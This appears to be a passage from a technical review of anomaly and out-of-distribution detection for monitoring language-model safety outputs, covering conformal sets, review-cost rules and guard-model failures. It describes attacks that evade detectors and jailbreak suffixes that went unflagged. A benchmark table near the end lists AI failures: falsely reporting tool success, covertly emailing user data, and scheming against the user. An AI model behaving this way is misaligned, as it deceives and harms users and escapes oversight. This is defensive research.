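Sets built from class probabilities are never empty at −8 or 12. Sadinle and colleagues regard the empty set as a defect and suggest filling it, for example with the most probable label, while Hechtlinger and colleagues regard it as the main benefit.

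Whether either set accepts the point 2 depends on the threshold. At an error level of 5%, the accepted regions no longer overlap, and even the density method leaves a narrow gap from 1.96 to 2.04, which contains the point. An output can therefore be outside both sets because it lies between them, so a reviewer should see its distance from each set along with the verdict.

The density method only has to order points correctly, since each threshold is a quantile of held-out scores, whereas the likelihood ratio depends on the density values themselves, which are hardest to estimate in the tails. Fitting each class separately also lets a developer add a new category of harm without refitting the others.

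Hechtlinger and colleagues fitted a density to each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. At an error level of 1%, their method returned the empty set for all 100 images of random noise. At 50%, it returned the empty set for all 11 Jackson Pollock paintings they tried, whereas a standard classifier assigned seven of them to a class such as "spider web" or "poncho" with a probability above one half. However, at the 50% level the method also returned the empty set for about a quarter of ordinary test images.

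Attackers can evade an empty-set rule by staying close to familiar examples. In tests on images altered to fool a classifier, with the error level set at 25%, two attacks that pushed the image towards a chosen wrong class got that class accepted in only 14% and 26% of cases. Two attacks that could produce any wrong class, and so changed the image less, succeeded in 68% and 72%.

### What separate densities leave out

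Fitting each class alone discards information about how the classes differ. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, show the effect in a ten-dimensional simulation. Two known classes differ only in the first coordinate, the outliers are unusual only in the second, and the other eight are noise. A density over all ten gives the noise coordinates as much weight as the two that matter.

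The proposed alternative, BCOPS, also uses an unlabelled sample of the data to be classified. For each known class, it trains a classifier to distinguish members of the class from that sample. If an input looks more like the unlabelled sample than like any known class, BCOPS assigns it the empty set. All the methods in the table had a target coverage of 95% for each known class.

| Method | Outliers given the empty set | Known examples given only the correct label |
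|---|---|---|
| Separate densities | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the known classes | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

Fitting a separate density to each class gave both labels to about 40% of the known examples. Even so, it caught outliers better than a classifier trained only on the two classes. BCOPS did best on both measures, but outliers made up a third of its unlabelled sample. A single strange output would give BCOPS's classifier almost nothing to learn from, and T3's batch features have the same weakness. Guan and Tibshirani leave the case of a single new input to future work.

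Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the other classes' densities from each class's density before applying the threshold, a simpler correction that doesn't need unlabelled data. This sharpens the boundary where classes meet, and points far from every class still get the empty set because all their densities are close to zero.

Guan and Tibshirani also show how to estimate what share of outliers get the empty set, without having to label any outliers. Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs, and the estimated class sizes are 9,500 familiar safe outputs and 300 familiar unsafe ones, which leaves 200 outliers. If 1% of familiar outputs get the empty set, they account for 98 empty sets. If there are 250 empty sets in total, the other 152 would belong to outliers, which is 76% of the 200. The estimate assumes that outliers never occur where a known class is dense. A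 new harm that looks like an ordinary cleaning tip would break that assumption, and the method would count it as safe.

### When a review is worth its cost

An unfamiliar output could also simply be blocked, or passed. Escalation makes sense only if it costs less than both.

Let p be the probability that an output is harmful. Suppose passing a harmful output costs 100, blocking a safe one costs 5, and a review costs 1 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are then:

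- Pass: 100p
- Block: 5(1 − p)
- Review: 1

Review has a lower expected loss than passing when p is above 1%, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 80%. Without a reviewer, the developer would pass outputs below p = 4.8% and block those above it. Passing and blocking both have an expected loss of 4.76 at that threshold, so review reduces the loss most there. Review would never be worthwhile if its own expected loss were above 4.76.

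Reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer misses a share m of harmful outputs and blocks a share w of safe ones, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 100mp + 5w(1 − p).

| Harmful outputs missed (m) | Safe outputs blocked (w) | Review is cheapest when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0% and 80% |
| 0% | 10% | 1.5% and 78% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.1% and 27% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.7% and 24% |
| 30% | 10% | 2.1% and 10% |
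| 50% | 10% | 3.0% and 6.4% |

If the reviewer misses one harmful output in ten, the upper limit falls from 80% to 27%. Above that limit, blocking everything has a lower expected loss than relying on the reviewer. Once m and w add up to 79% or more, review is never the best option with these loss values. Reviewers are probably less accurate on unfamiliar material, such as an answer in a language they can't read, so the case for escalating these outputs is weaker than the perfect-reviewer figures suggest.

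The range is also far from symmetrical around 50%. Even when an output has only a 2% chance of harm, a perfect review has a lower expected loss than passing it. A rule that escalates only outputs with a predicted probability near 50% would never send it to a reviewer. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, make a related point about rare classes. If one example in ten is positive, a calibrated model with no other information predicts 10%, so a prediction near 50% doesn't mean the model lacks information. They show that the best examples to abstain on depend on the measure the developer wants to improve.

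In the two-Gaussian example with equal classes, outputs between 0.85 and 2.35 have a 1% to 80% chance of harm, so an output at 2 goes to a reviewer. If only one output in 1,000 is unsafe, that range moves to between 2.58 and 4.07. The chance of harm at 2 falls to 0.1%, and passing the output then has the lowest expected loss.

The cost rule doesn't send the point −8 to a reviewer in either case. In the first, the calculated chance of harm is practically zero, so the rule passes it. In the second, where the unsafe class is wider and the classes are equal in size, the chance is practically one, so the rule blocks it. A cost rule that uses probabilities from the two densities escalates only ambiguous outputs, however strange the others are.

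### One rule for risk and unfamiliarity

To escalate −8 as well, the calculation has to allow for outputs that come from neither class. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal rule for this case. Let π be the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, p_O their density, p_I the density of familiar inputs, and r(x) the expected loss of the best automatic verdict if x is familiar. The loss is ε₁ for escalating a familiar input, ε₂ for deciding automatically on an OOD input, and ε₃ for escalating an OOD input. They assume ε₃ is less than ε₂.

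At a point x, the expected costs of the two actions are proportional to:

- Automatic verdict: (1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) ε₂
- Escalation: (1 − π) p_I(x) ε₁ + π p_O(x) ε₃

Dividing both by (1 − π) p_I(x) and rearranging gives a score:

s(x) = r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · p_O(x)/p_I(x)

The system should escalate an output to human review when s(x) is greater than ε₁. If there are no OOD inputs, π is zero and the score reduces to the classification risk r(x), as in Chow's approach. If the OOD density p_O is the same everywhere, the term added to r(x) depends only on how low the in-distribution density p_I is, as in distance rejection.

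Suppose 1% of outputs are OOD and are spread evenly between −20 and 20, so p_O is 0.025. Familiar outputs come equally from the two Gaussians. A review has a loss of 1, and an automatic verdict on an OOD output has an average loss of 11.

| Output | Risk r(x) | Density ratio p_O/p_I | Score s(x) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | almost 0 | 10¹³ | 10¹² | escalate |
| 0 | 0.034 | 0.13 | 0.046 | pass |
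| 2 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 2.55 | escalate |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.014 | block |

The rule now escalates both problem cases, for separate reasons. With the wider unsafe class, the score at −8 falls to about 1.7 million, still far above 1. On the far side of the safe class, escalation begins at about −2.96. If 10% of outputs were OOD, it would begin at about −2 and escalate 2% of ordinary safe outputs on that side.

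The rule replaces the assumption about the unsafe tail with assumptions about π, p_O and ε₂. These values can't be estimated from the reference sets, which by definition contain no OOD examples. At −8 the score is so large that the exact values hardly matter, but they determine where escalation begins.

The cost ε₂ also implies a harm rate. If the system passed every OOD output, a value of 11 would mean that 11% of them were harmful. If only 0.5% were harmful, passing them would cost 0.5 on average, less than a review. ε₂ would then no longer exceed ε₃, and unfamiliarity alone would not justify escalation.

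Franc and colleagues recognise that such costs are hard to set. In a second version, the developer instead sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to decide automatically and a maximum share of OOD inputs to let through. The optimal score still adds a multiple of the density ratio to the classification risk, and the developer doesn't need to know π.

One recommended approach combines two existing scores, one for catching misclassifications and one for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In a synthetic test, the system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD ones. Classification risk alone could not meet both limits. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it accepted, and the combination lowered this to 13.3%.

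*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule, which adds a term for out-of-distribution inputs to the classifier's lack of confidence. It also gives an example where the optimal rule rejects every input while Chow's rule accepts them all.

### Low confidence selects different outputs

Many practical systems send a case to human review only when the model's confidence is low. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a guard for prompts in Bangla, including dialects, informal spellings and mixtures with English. A classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, safe or "safe-sensitive", meaning it touches on a difficult subject but deserves a helpful answer. The guard refuses a prompt if the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. It sends any other prompt to review if the most probable class has a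 probability of 0.55 or less, and allows the rest.

This rule targets ambiguity, but not always the kind that matters. A prompt with probabilities of 0.5 for safe and 0.5 for safe-sensitive goes to review, even though the right response in either case is to answer it. A prompt with probabilities of 0.42 for unsafe, 0.56 for safe and 0.02 for safe-sensitive skips review, although the example costs would put it well inside the range for review if those probabilities are calibrated.

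The rule doesn't measure how far a prompt is from the training data. The classifier relies largely on character and word sequences that it saw in training. If a prompt contained none of them, only simple measures such as length and script would determine the verdict, which could be confident or uncertain.

Hassan and Hossain had no human reviewer in their tests, so they recorded each "review" as a refusal or a request for clarification. They report a test set of 354 prompts, but the percentages for the guard, and for three of the four models it protected, fit a set of 186 (96 harmful and 90 harmless). If that was the actual size, the guard refused 85 harmful and 18 harmless prompts outright and sent 5 harmful and 20 harmless ones to review. A competent reviewer could therefore have released 20 of the 38 harmless prompts that the guard held back.

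At the example costs, passing those 25 prompts would cost 500 and refusing them all would cost 100. A perfect reviewer would cost 25. A reviewer who missed 10% of harmful prompts and blocked 10% of harmless ones would cost 85 on average, but missing 30% of harmful prompts would raise that to 185, more than refusing them all. Half of the test prompts were harmful, probably a much larger share than in a review queue on an ordinary service.

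Unfamiliar text can also produce low confidence. With the same three models, the guarded system refused 11 of 15 harmless prompts in dialect, and Hassan and Hossain think the guard treats dialect and unusual spelling as uncertain. But the training data included dialect, so this test doesn't show how the guard would handle a form of writing absent from that data.

A model can also learn to defer. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model trained to answer "yes", "no" or "to be determined" using labelled examples of all three. The model reached 83% accuracy on 44,597 test cases and was somewhat worse at recognising cases to defer than at recognising the other two. Training on examples of incomplete or contradictory evidence can teach a model to recognise ambiguity, but it may still confidently answer "yes" when an output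 resembles none of those examples.

### How often outputs outside both sets are harmful

With a perfect reviewer and the example costs, escalating every output outside both sets is the best policy if between 1% and 80% of those outputs are harmful. Neither Guan and Tibshirani nor Hechtlinger and colleagues measured that percentage for language model outputs. Their outliers were photographs, handwritten digits, simulated points and network connections.

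The network data come closest to a safety problem. Guan and Tibshirani trained BCOPS on normal connections and two types of attack, then tested it on data that also included other types of attack. It gave the empty set to 97.3% of the new attacks, while an ordinary random forest classified more than half of them as normal. Judging by the published rates, BCOPS abstained on about 8,700 connections, of which only about 30 were normal, so blocking them all would have been more practical than reviewing them.

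But every unfamiliar type in that test was an attack, so the choice of data guaranteed a high harm rate. In the Swahili experiment by Feng and colleagues, every unfamiliar conversation was harmless, so reviewers would have found no harm. The rate on a real service depends on whether its unfamiliar outputs come mostly from attacks or from ordinary use in new languages, subjects and formats. The value of review also depends on whether the automatic verdict would have been wrong, since a guard model that handles unfamiliar text well makes few errors for a reviewer to correct.

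A developer can estimate the harm rate by having people review a random sample of outputs from outside both sets. If a sample of 300 contains no harmful outputs, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and at the example costs the developer could start passing such outputs. The estimate applies only while the mix of unfamiliar outputs stays the same, and it assumes that the reviewers recognise harm.

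Review can also help with later decisions, because the developer can add each reviewed output to a reference set. The Swahili experiment showed that adding a few examples can greatly reduce the share of outputs flagged, so a few reviews could prevent thousands of later ones. But if a reviewer labels a new kind of attack as safe and the developer adds it to the safe set, later attacks of that kind may pass without review.

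## When distance tracks topic, style or source instead of harm

Reviewing unfamiliar outputs is worthwhile only if unfamiliarity is related to harm. Two texts can have distant embeddings because they differ in subject, length, language or the website they came from. If a benchmark's safe and unsafe items differ in any of these ways, a detector can separate them without responding to harm.

Suppose a detector gives every social-media post a score of 1 and every instruction to an AI assistant a score of 0. If a benchmark's safe items are all instructions and its harmful items are all posts, the detector's AUROC is 1. Replacing half of the safe items with harmless posts lowers the AUROC only to 0.75, because harmful posts outscore the instructions and tie with the harmless posts. The AUROC falls to 0.5 only when every safe item is a post.

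### Results with and without a shared source

Sceptics expect one-class detectors to do well when safe and harmful items come from different sources and badly when they share one. T3's results mostly fit this. Its AUROC was 0.99 at separating offensive tweets from instructions, but about 0.5 on HH-RLHF, where both classes are responses to the same prompts. Ganguly and colleagues claim false positive rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. That figure probably comes from OffensEval, where only the harmful items were tweets. The many tweets that OffensEval's annotators labelled inoffensive would have been a fairer set of safe items.

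Text-ADBench, by Xiao and Fan, shows a similar pattern in ordinary text. The detectors it tested did well on spam, which differs from other messages in purpose and vocabulary, but hardly better than chance on film reviews, where both classes share a subject and source and differ only in sentiment. The benchmark treats one class in each labelled dataset as the anomalies, so a high score shows only that the detector picks up the difference the labels describe.

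T3's result on OR-Bench doesn't fit the sceptics' account. The reference set, the safe test prompts and the toxic prompts all came from that benchmark, so a difference in source can't explain the AUROC of 0.934. T3's batch features probably helped, since the 600 toxic prompts arrived together.

T3's multilingual results are weaker evidence because the test had no harmless prompts in languages other than English. A detector that flagged everything not written in English would also have caught all the harmful prompts in those languages.

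### Controls for source, subject and style

The strictest control for outputs is to compare safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, as Kadadekar did when he found that the safe centroid performed close to chance. Matching prompts removes most differences in subject but not in style, since a refusal may be shorter than a recipe and use fewer lists. The remedy is to report a baseline that uses only length and surface style, and to credit the detector only for its improvement over that baseline.

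When matched prompts don't exist, a developer can match sources. Every forum, dataset or language that contributes harmful items should also contribute harmless ones, and the developer should compute the AUROC within each source before averaging. Pooling the sources first brings back the problem in the opening example, where a detector that couldn't detect harm scored 0.75.

An easier check needs no harmful examples. The developer scores two harmless collections, such as inoffensive tweets and ordinary instructions, and computes the AUROC between them. If it is 0.99, then the same AUROC for offensive tweets against instructions is no evidence that the detector responds to offensiveness.

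Matching may remove a real signal. If most harmful outputs on a service concern weapons and most safe ones concern recipes, a detector that reacts to the subject of weapons does catch harm, which a matched test would not measure. The unmatched AUROC better estimates performance on that service, provided that the test data reflect its traffic. But the detector would also flag a museum's questions about old rifles and miss a poisonous recipe, and only the matched test would reveal that weakness.

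### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

The sceptics' second objection is that low density is the wrong thing to look for, and better benchmarks wouldn't answer it. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues were among several groups to report that generative models can assign *higher* likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data, as happened with the house numbers in the Forte tests.

Even a well-fitted density model can score a new kind of output as more typical than the safe outputs it was fitted to. Suppose safe embeddings have 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the new outputs have the same mean but a variance of only 0.25 in each coordinate. The average squared distance from the mean is 100 for the safe outputs and 25 for the new ones. Log density falls by half the squared distance, so the new outputs score 37.5 nats higher on average. Formulaic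 text that varies little could score higher for the same reason.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the image results. Some blame imperfect density estimates, and others blame the gap between density and typicality in high dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that neither explanation is enough, because the problem remains even with a perfect density model in one dimension.

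### Why rankings depend on the representation

Their argument starts from a principle. Given unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same verdicts after any continuous, invertible change of representation, because such a change loses no information. A perfect classifier meets this requirement. Densities don't, because they change with the local stretching of the space:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

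Here f maps the old representation x to the new one, and J is the matrix of the derivatives of f. The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose, for example, that the natural logarithm of a safe answer's length in words follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the logarithm of 100. On the log scale, the density is 0.40 at 100 words and 0.24 at 37 words, and 100 words is the most normal length. Dividing by the length gives the density per word, which is 0.0040 at 100 words and 0.0066 at 37, and 37 words is now the most normal length. Both densities are correct, but they rank the two answers in opposite order.

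A linear map stretches space equally everywhere, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. Neural encoders aren't linear, so two encoders can rank the same texts differently even if neither loses any information.

Le Lan and Dinh prove three stronger results:

- A suitable change of representation makes almost any distribution uniform. Every point then has the same density, and a test for typicality based on density passes every point too.
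- For any positive, continuous score that stays above some fixed minimum, a map that alters a single coordinate makes the new density equal to that score. The map can therefore reverse the ranking of inliers and outliers.
- In two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. An encoder trained to produce a standard Gaussian therefore gives no guarantee either.

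They also build an image in which white pixels are rare and nearly all the others are almost black. (The printed share of white pixels, 1001⁻³, seems to be a misprint for 1/1001, which the other numbers require.) Under a perfect density model, white pixels are no more unusual than black ones, because the white ones span a much smaller range of colours. A few near-identical harmful answers in a reference set could look normal for the same reason.

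These results show that density comes with no guarantee, but they don't show that it usually fails. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. A developer might also reject the principle itself, arguing that a sentence encoder places texts of similar meaning together and that the detector should use this knowledge. But the safety claim then depends on the encoder, so someone has to show that its distances reflect harm. T3's neighbourhood features also need this evidence, because changing the representation changes distances as well as densities.

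### Choosing what to compare with

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because changing the representation divides both by the same stretching factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but a ratio requires a background distribution, and choosing one means guessing where anomalies occur.

Thresholding a single density makes that guess implicitly, because it gives the same ranking as the ratio of that density to a uniform background. Measuring density per word therefore assumes that anomalous answers are spread evenly over word counts, while using a log scale assumes that they are spread evenly over the logarithm of the word count. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel made the assumption explicit in 2005 by treating anomaly detection as a classification problem, with the observed data as one class and a chosen reference distribution as the other. On this view, the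 developer of a one-class detector selects the second class by choosing a representation.

Li and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability that x is out-of-distribution is proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine the numerator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data have mean 0 and unfamiliar data have mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar data ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A Gaussian centred very far to the left fits the data very poorly, but its density falls steadily from left to right, so it achieves an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible. If the unfamiliar data had mean −2 instead, the same model would get 0.079.

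They found a similar conflict in a real model. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of ResNet-50, an image classifier, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with the identity matrix. The Gaussians fit familiar images less well, but detected unfamiliar ones better at every step.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues helps explain why detectors pick up topic and source. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in which the reference data vary, but only some of those directions help detect a given kind of unfamiliar image. When they kept only the most useful principal components, using the unfamiliar images to choose them, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But components chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets. Text embeddings probably contain many directions for subject and style and fewer for harm, and safe examples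 don't show which ones to ignore.

Sometimes no direction in a model's features usefully separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Language models and sentence encoders learn from far more varied data than three classes of photographs, and scale does seem to help, but slowly. On the hardest test, even the largest image model had an error of more than 5% that Li and colleagues call irreducible. They estimated it with a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a nonlinear method might do somewhat better.

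Adding a class for "anything else" doesn't solve the problem in general either. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### One-class detectors on hidden states

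Most of that evidence comes from images. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of one-class detectors on language models' own responses. They gave many prompts to six models, from Qwen2 1.5B to Gemma 4 26B, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each response in one middle-to-late layer.

The safe set has about 206,000 items per model. It combines general data, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and Alpaca instructions, with the harmless parts of the safety benchmarks. The unsafe items, about 314,000 per model, come from BeaverTails, ToxiGen and HarmBench, which includes attacks by eight algorithms. The detectors learned from 80% of the safe set, and the other 20% were the safe items in the test.

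The two new methods use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as 16,384 features, most of them zero. They then group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. FreqMask-KM keeps only the 25 to 400 features most often active in the safe data, and scores a new response by the sum of the absolute differences between its features and the centre of the nearest cluster. LearnedMask-LoRA learns a separate selection of features for each cluster, and scores a response by the error in reconstructing its hidden state.

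The idea is that neighbouring safe responses share a small set of active features, so the detector has far fewer dimensions to model than the hidden state has. On Llama 3 8B, when each cluster was limited to its own most active features, 22 principal components explained 90% of the variance in a typical cluster, compared with 72 for the full feature space.

The table covers the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. CVDD is a version of Deep SVDD with several centres. Recall is the average at a false positive rate of 5%.

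| Method | Average AUROC | Range across models | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (trained on both classes) | 0.986 | 0.972–0.993 | 94% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 0.896–0.919 | 62% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 0.856–0.937 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 0.861–0.942 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 0.843–0.914 | 48% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 0.829–0.886 | 44% |
| CVDD | 0.692 | 0.665–0.712 | 38% |
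| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 0.389–0.665 | 6% |

The classical density methods did about as well as the new ones. A Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariances and no sparse features came within 0.006 of the best average AUROC. Deep SVDD did no better than chance. At a 5% false positive rate, even the best one-class method missed more than a third of the unsafe items.

Chen and colleagues attribute the success of their methods to local sparsity, but their ablations give mixed support for this. Restricting the features improved AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.090 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Choosing the most active features separately for each cluster should help if sparsity is local, but it averaged 0.790, well below the 0.904 that FreqMask-KM achieved with one selection for all clusters. They also prove that FreqMask-KM needs relatively few safe examples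 to approximate an ideal version of itself but, as they point out, the theorem doesn't show that the ideal version separates safe examples from unsafe ones.

### How well the study controls for source

Including the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen makes this a fairer test than comparing tweets with instructions, but it only partly controls for source, because the safe items also include mathematics and code. If 80% of the safe test items came from sources unlike the unsafe ones, a detector that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.90, about the same as the best methods in the table. Scoring the detectors separately on each benchmark's own safe and unsafe items would show how much of the score depends on source.

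The safe items in HarmBench are the model's correct refusals, so a detector might separate refusals from other responses instead of safe responses from unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues describe the BeaverTails items as requests for harmful content, but the hidden states come from the model's own answers, so some items counted as unsafe may be refusals.

The detectors seem to use more than subject matter. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses activated nearly the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model, so the scores depend mostly on how strongly those features are active. If the features represent topics, safe and unsafe responses in the same cluster share their topics and differ in something else, which could be harm but could also be style or length.

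The results also depend heavily on settings that Chen and colleagues chose by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples.

| Change to FreqMask-KM | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B: 50 features to 200 | 0.378 | 0.915 |
| Ministral 8B: 50 clusters to 100 | 0.914 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3 8B: layer 24 to layer 25 (HarmBench only) | 0.799 | 0.956 |

The original choice of layer followed a rule of thumb, not these scores. Still, moving one layer changed the result by 0.157, which gives Le Lan and Dinh's argument some practical support. A developer with only safe examples could not have told which layer was better.

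### Harmless text from new sources

Chen and colleagues also tested two harmless collections that were absent from the reference set, HellaSwag (passages to complete) and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. With the threshold still set to flag 5% of familiar safe responses, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones, and more than 60% on four of the six models.

When the safe items included the new collections, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. LearnedMask-LoRA's AUROC was below 0.5 on all six models. This is strong evidence that the raw scores depend more on whether the source is unfamiliar than on whether the content is harmful.

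The defenders' best reply is that a small number of labels can repair most of the damage. Chen and colleagues took 1% of the unsafe items (about 3,100) and 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540). They then adjusted the scores separately in each cluster:

g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c

Here s(x) is the original score and c is the response's cluster. Logistic regression fits a_c and b_c, with a penalty that keeps them near values shared across clusters when a cluster has few labels. The adjustment has to differ between clusters because applying the same increasing function to every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

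AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990 for both methods on all six models, and the share of new harmless responses flagged fell to 4.1% or less. LearnedMask-LoRA then beat the supervised probe on every model. Even with around ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM reached an AUROC of 0.730 to 0.892.

The adjustment works because different kinds of text fall into different clusters. Two to nine clusters held half of the unsafe items, one to three held half of the new harmless ones, and these two groups of clusters never overlapped. On Llama 3 8B, one cluster held 60,372 unsafe items and 510 safe ones. The adjusted detector can therefore do well partly by learning which clusters usually contain harm, and so perhaps which subjects or formats do. A harmful response that resembled HellaSwag's passages might then go unflagged.

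The labelled harmless examples also came from the same two collections as the test examples. The experiment shows that a developer can quickly correct false alarms for a new kind of traffic after seeing some of it, but not that the correction carries over to a third kind.

Harmful responses can also resemble the data a detector treats as normal. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues attacked two models with jailbreak suffixes optimised to stop them from refusing 50 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 49 requests with Llama 3 8B and 47 with Qwen2 1.5B. FreqMask-KM flagged none of the responses, even though the suffixes were not optimised against its score. With no detections in 50 attempts, the true detection rate for such attacks is probably below 6%. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the detector is robust to adaptive attacks, and they advise against using unsupervised detectors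 as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

### When topic is the target

Sensitivity to topic is a fault in a harm detector, but it is useful for keeping a chatbot on its subject. *Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) tested one-class SVMs for this purpose on hidden states from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. The permitted topics were machine learning and AI safety, so "What are the components of an LSTM cell?" counted as on topic and a request for a margarita recipe did not.

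Pan fitted a separate SVM to each layer, training it on 20 on-topic examples. Pan used another 20 examples, half of them off topic, to set the threshold, and a final 20 for testing. Several layers separated on-topic from off-topic examples very well, though performance varied considerably between layers.

The test is too small to show how well the method works. With ten off-topic examples, one miss lowers recall by 10 percentage points, and even ten out of ten is compatible with a true recall of about 74%. Trying every layer on the same 20 examples also makes it likely that some layer will look good by chance.

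Pan presents the method as a way to detect factual errors and hallucinations as well as changes of topic, but his off-topic examples are all about unrelated subjects. A false statement about LSTM cells would probably stay inside the boundary. The method makes most sense where going off topic is itself against the rules. A household-advice assistant that must not give legal advice could use it to catch an answer about tenancy law, but it would not catch the bleach recipe, which is on topic.

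## Whether unfamiliar outputs are the ones a safety classifier misses

An anomaly detector that responds to unfamiliar text instead of harm can still be useful beside a guard model if the guard makes its mistakes on unfamiliar text. Suppose the guard catches 60 of 100 harmful outputs and the detector catches 30. If the detector's 30 are all among the guard's 60, the detector adds nothing. If they are all among the 40 that the guard missed, the pair catches 90. If the two make their mistakes independently, the pair catches about 72. The detector's recall is 30% in all three cases, so recall alone is a poor guide to how much the detector adds.

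The guard and the detector also have to share one limit on false alarms. If together they may flag only 1% of safe outputs, the guard's threshold usually has to rise to offset the detector's false alarms, and the guard then catches fewer unsafe outputs.

### Confident mistakes

Escalating low-confidence verdicts already catches some of a guard's mistakes. An anomaly score adds most when the guard is confidently wrong, which happens even with strong guards. *Safety Reconstructed* measures the share of benchmark items that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers in that comparison but had a substantially higher rate of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's proposed model.

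A safety classifier's accuracy can also fall sharply on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares classifiers' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91% of the public prompts and 34% of the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.3 percentage points. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts or on similar data. With 145 prompts, the 34% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, much smaller than the 57-point drop.

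Training a second model to predict the guard's mistakes helps only partly, because that model also has to handle unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on 13 datasets that they had not trained on. All of them did better than assuming the guard is always right, but even the best-calibrated one's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on average. Bachar and colleagues' escalation rule relies on a probability of this kind.

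Simple classifiers can fail in the same way. A classifier based on word counts gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so it can miss an attack that uses new vocabulary. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) screens prompts with a linear SVM that uses word counts, giving more weight to words that few prompts contain. A 2026 follow-up, GuardChain, trained word-count classifiers on jailbreaks from four sources and tested them on 3,196 attacks from five others.

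GuardChain's word-count stage blocks a prompt if the estimated probability of an attack is above 65%, passes it if the probability is below 35%, and otherwise sends it to a neural model. The paper reports that 2,307 of the attacks (72.2%) received confident benign verdicts. Its own counts suggest a lower figure, because the pipeline escalated 397 of those attacks and the neural model caught them. At most 1,910 (60%) can have received confident benign verdicts, and those required only an estimated attack probability below 35%.

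When the neural model saw every prompt, it caught 97.5% of the attacks. But the test included only 100 harmless prompts, and the published accuracy implies that the model flagged about 40 of them. These results show that confident errors are common on unfamiliar attacks, but GuardChain had no anomaly detector, so they don't show whether a measure of familiarity would find those errors.

### The MOOD benchmark

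Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), released in May 2026, to test whether a measure of unfamiliarity finds the failures that a safety classifier, or guard, misses. Existing guards have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure they have never seen, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from HH-RLHF. One language model wrote responses at a specified level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each one was.

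They then tested the guards on seven types of failure that they had kept out of that set.

| Failure | Published example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user encodes a question about sabotaging an airliner | 583 |
| Missing tools | A playlist tool returns an error, and the assistant claims success | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails out the user's data | 1,488 |
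| Insecure code | The assistant writes a database query that an attacker could manipulate | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant's private reasoning plans to put the user in danger | 1,006 |
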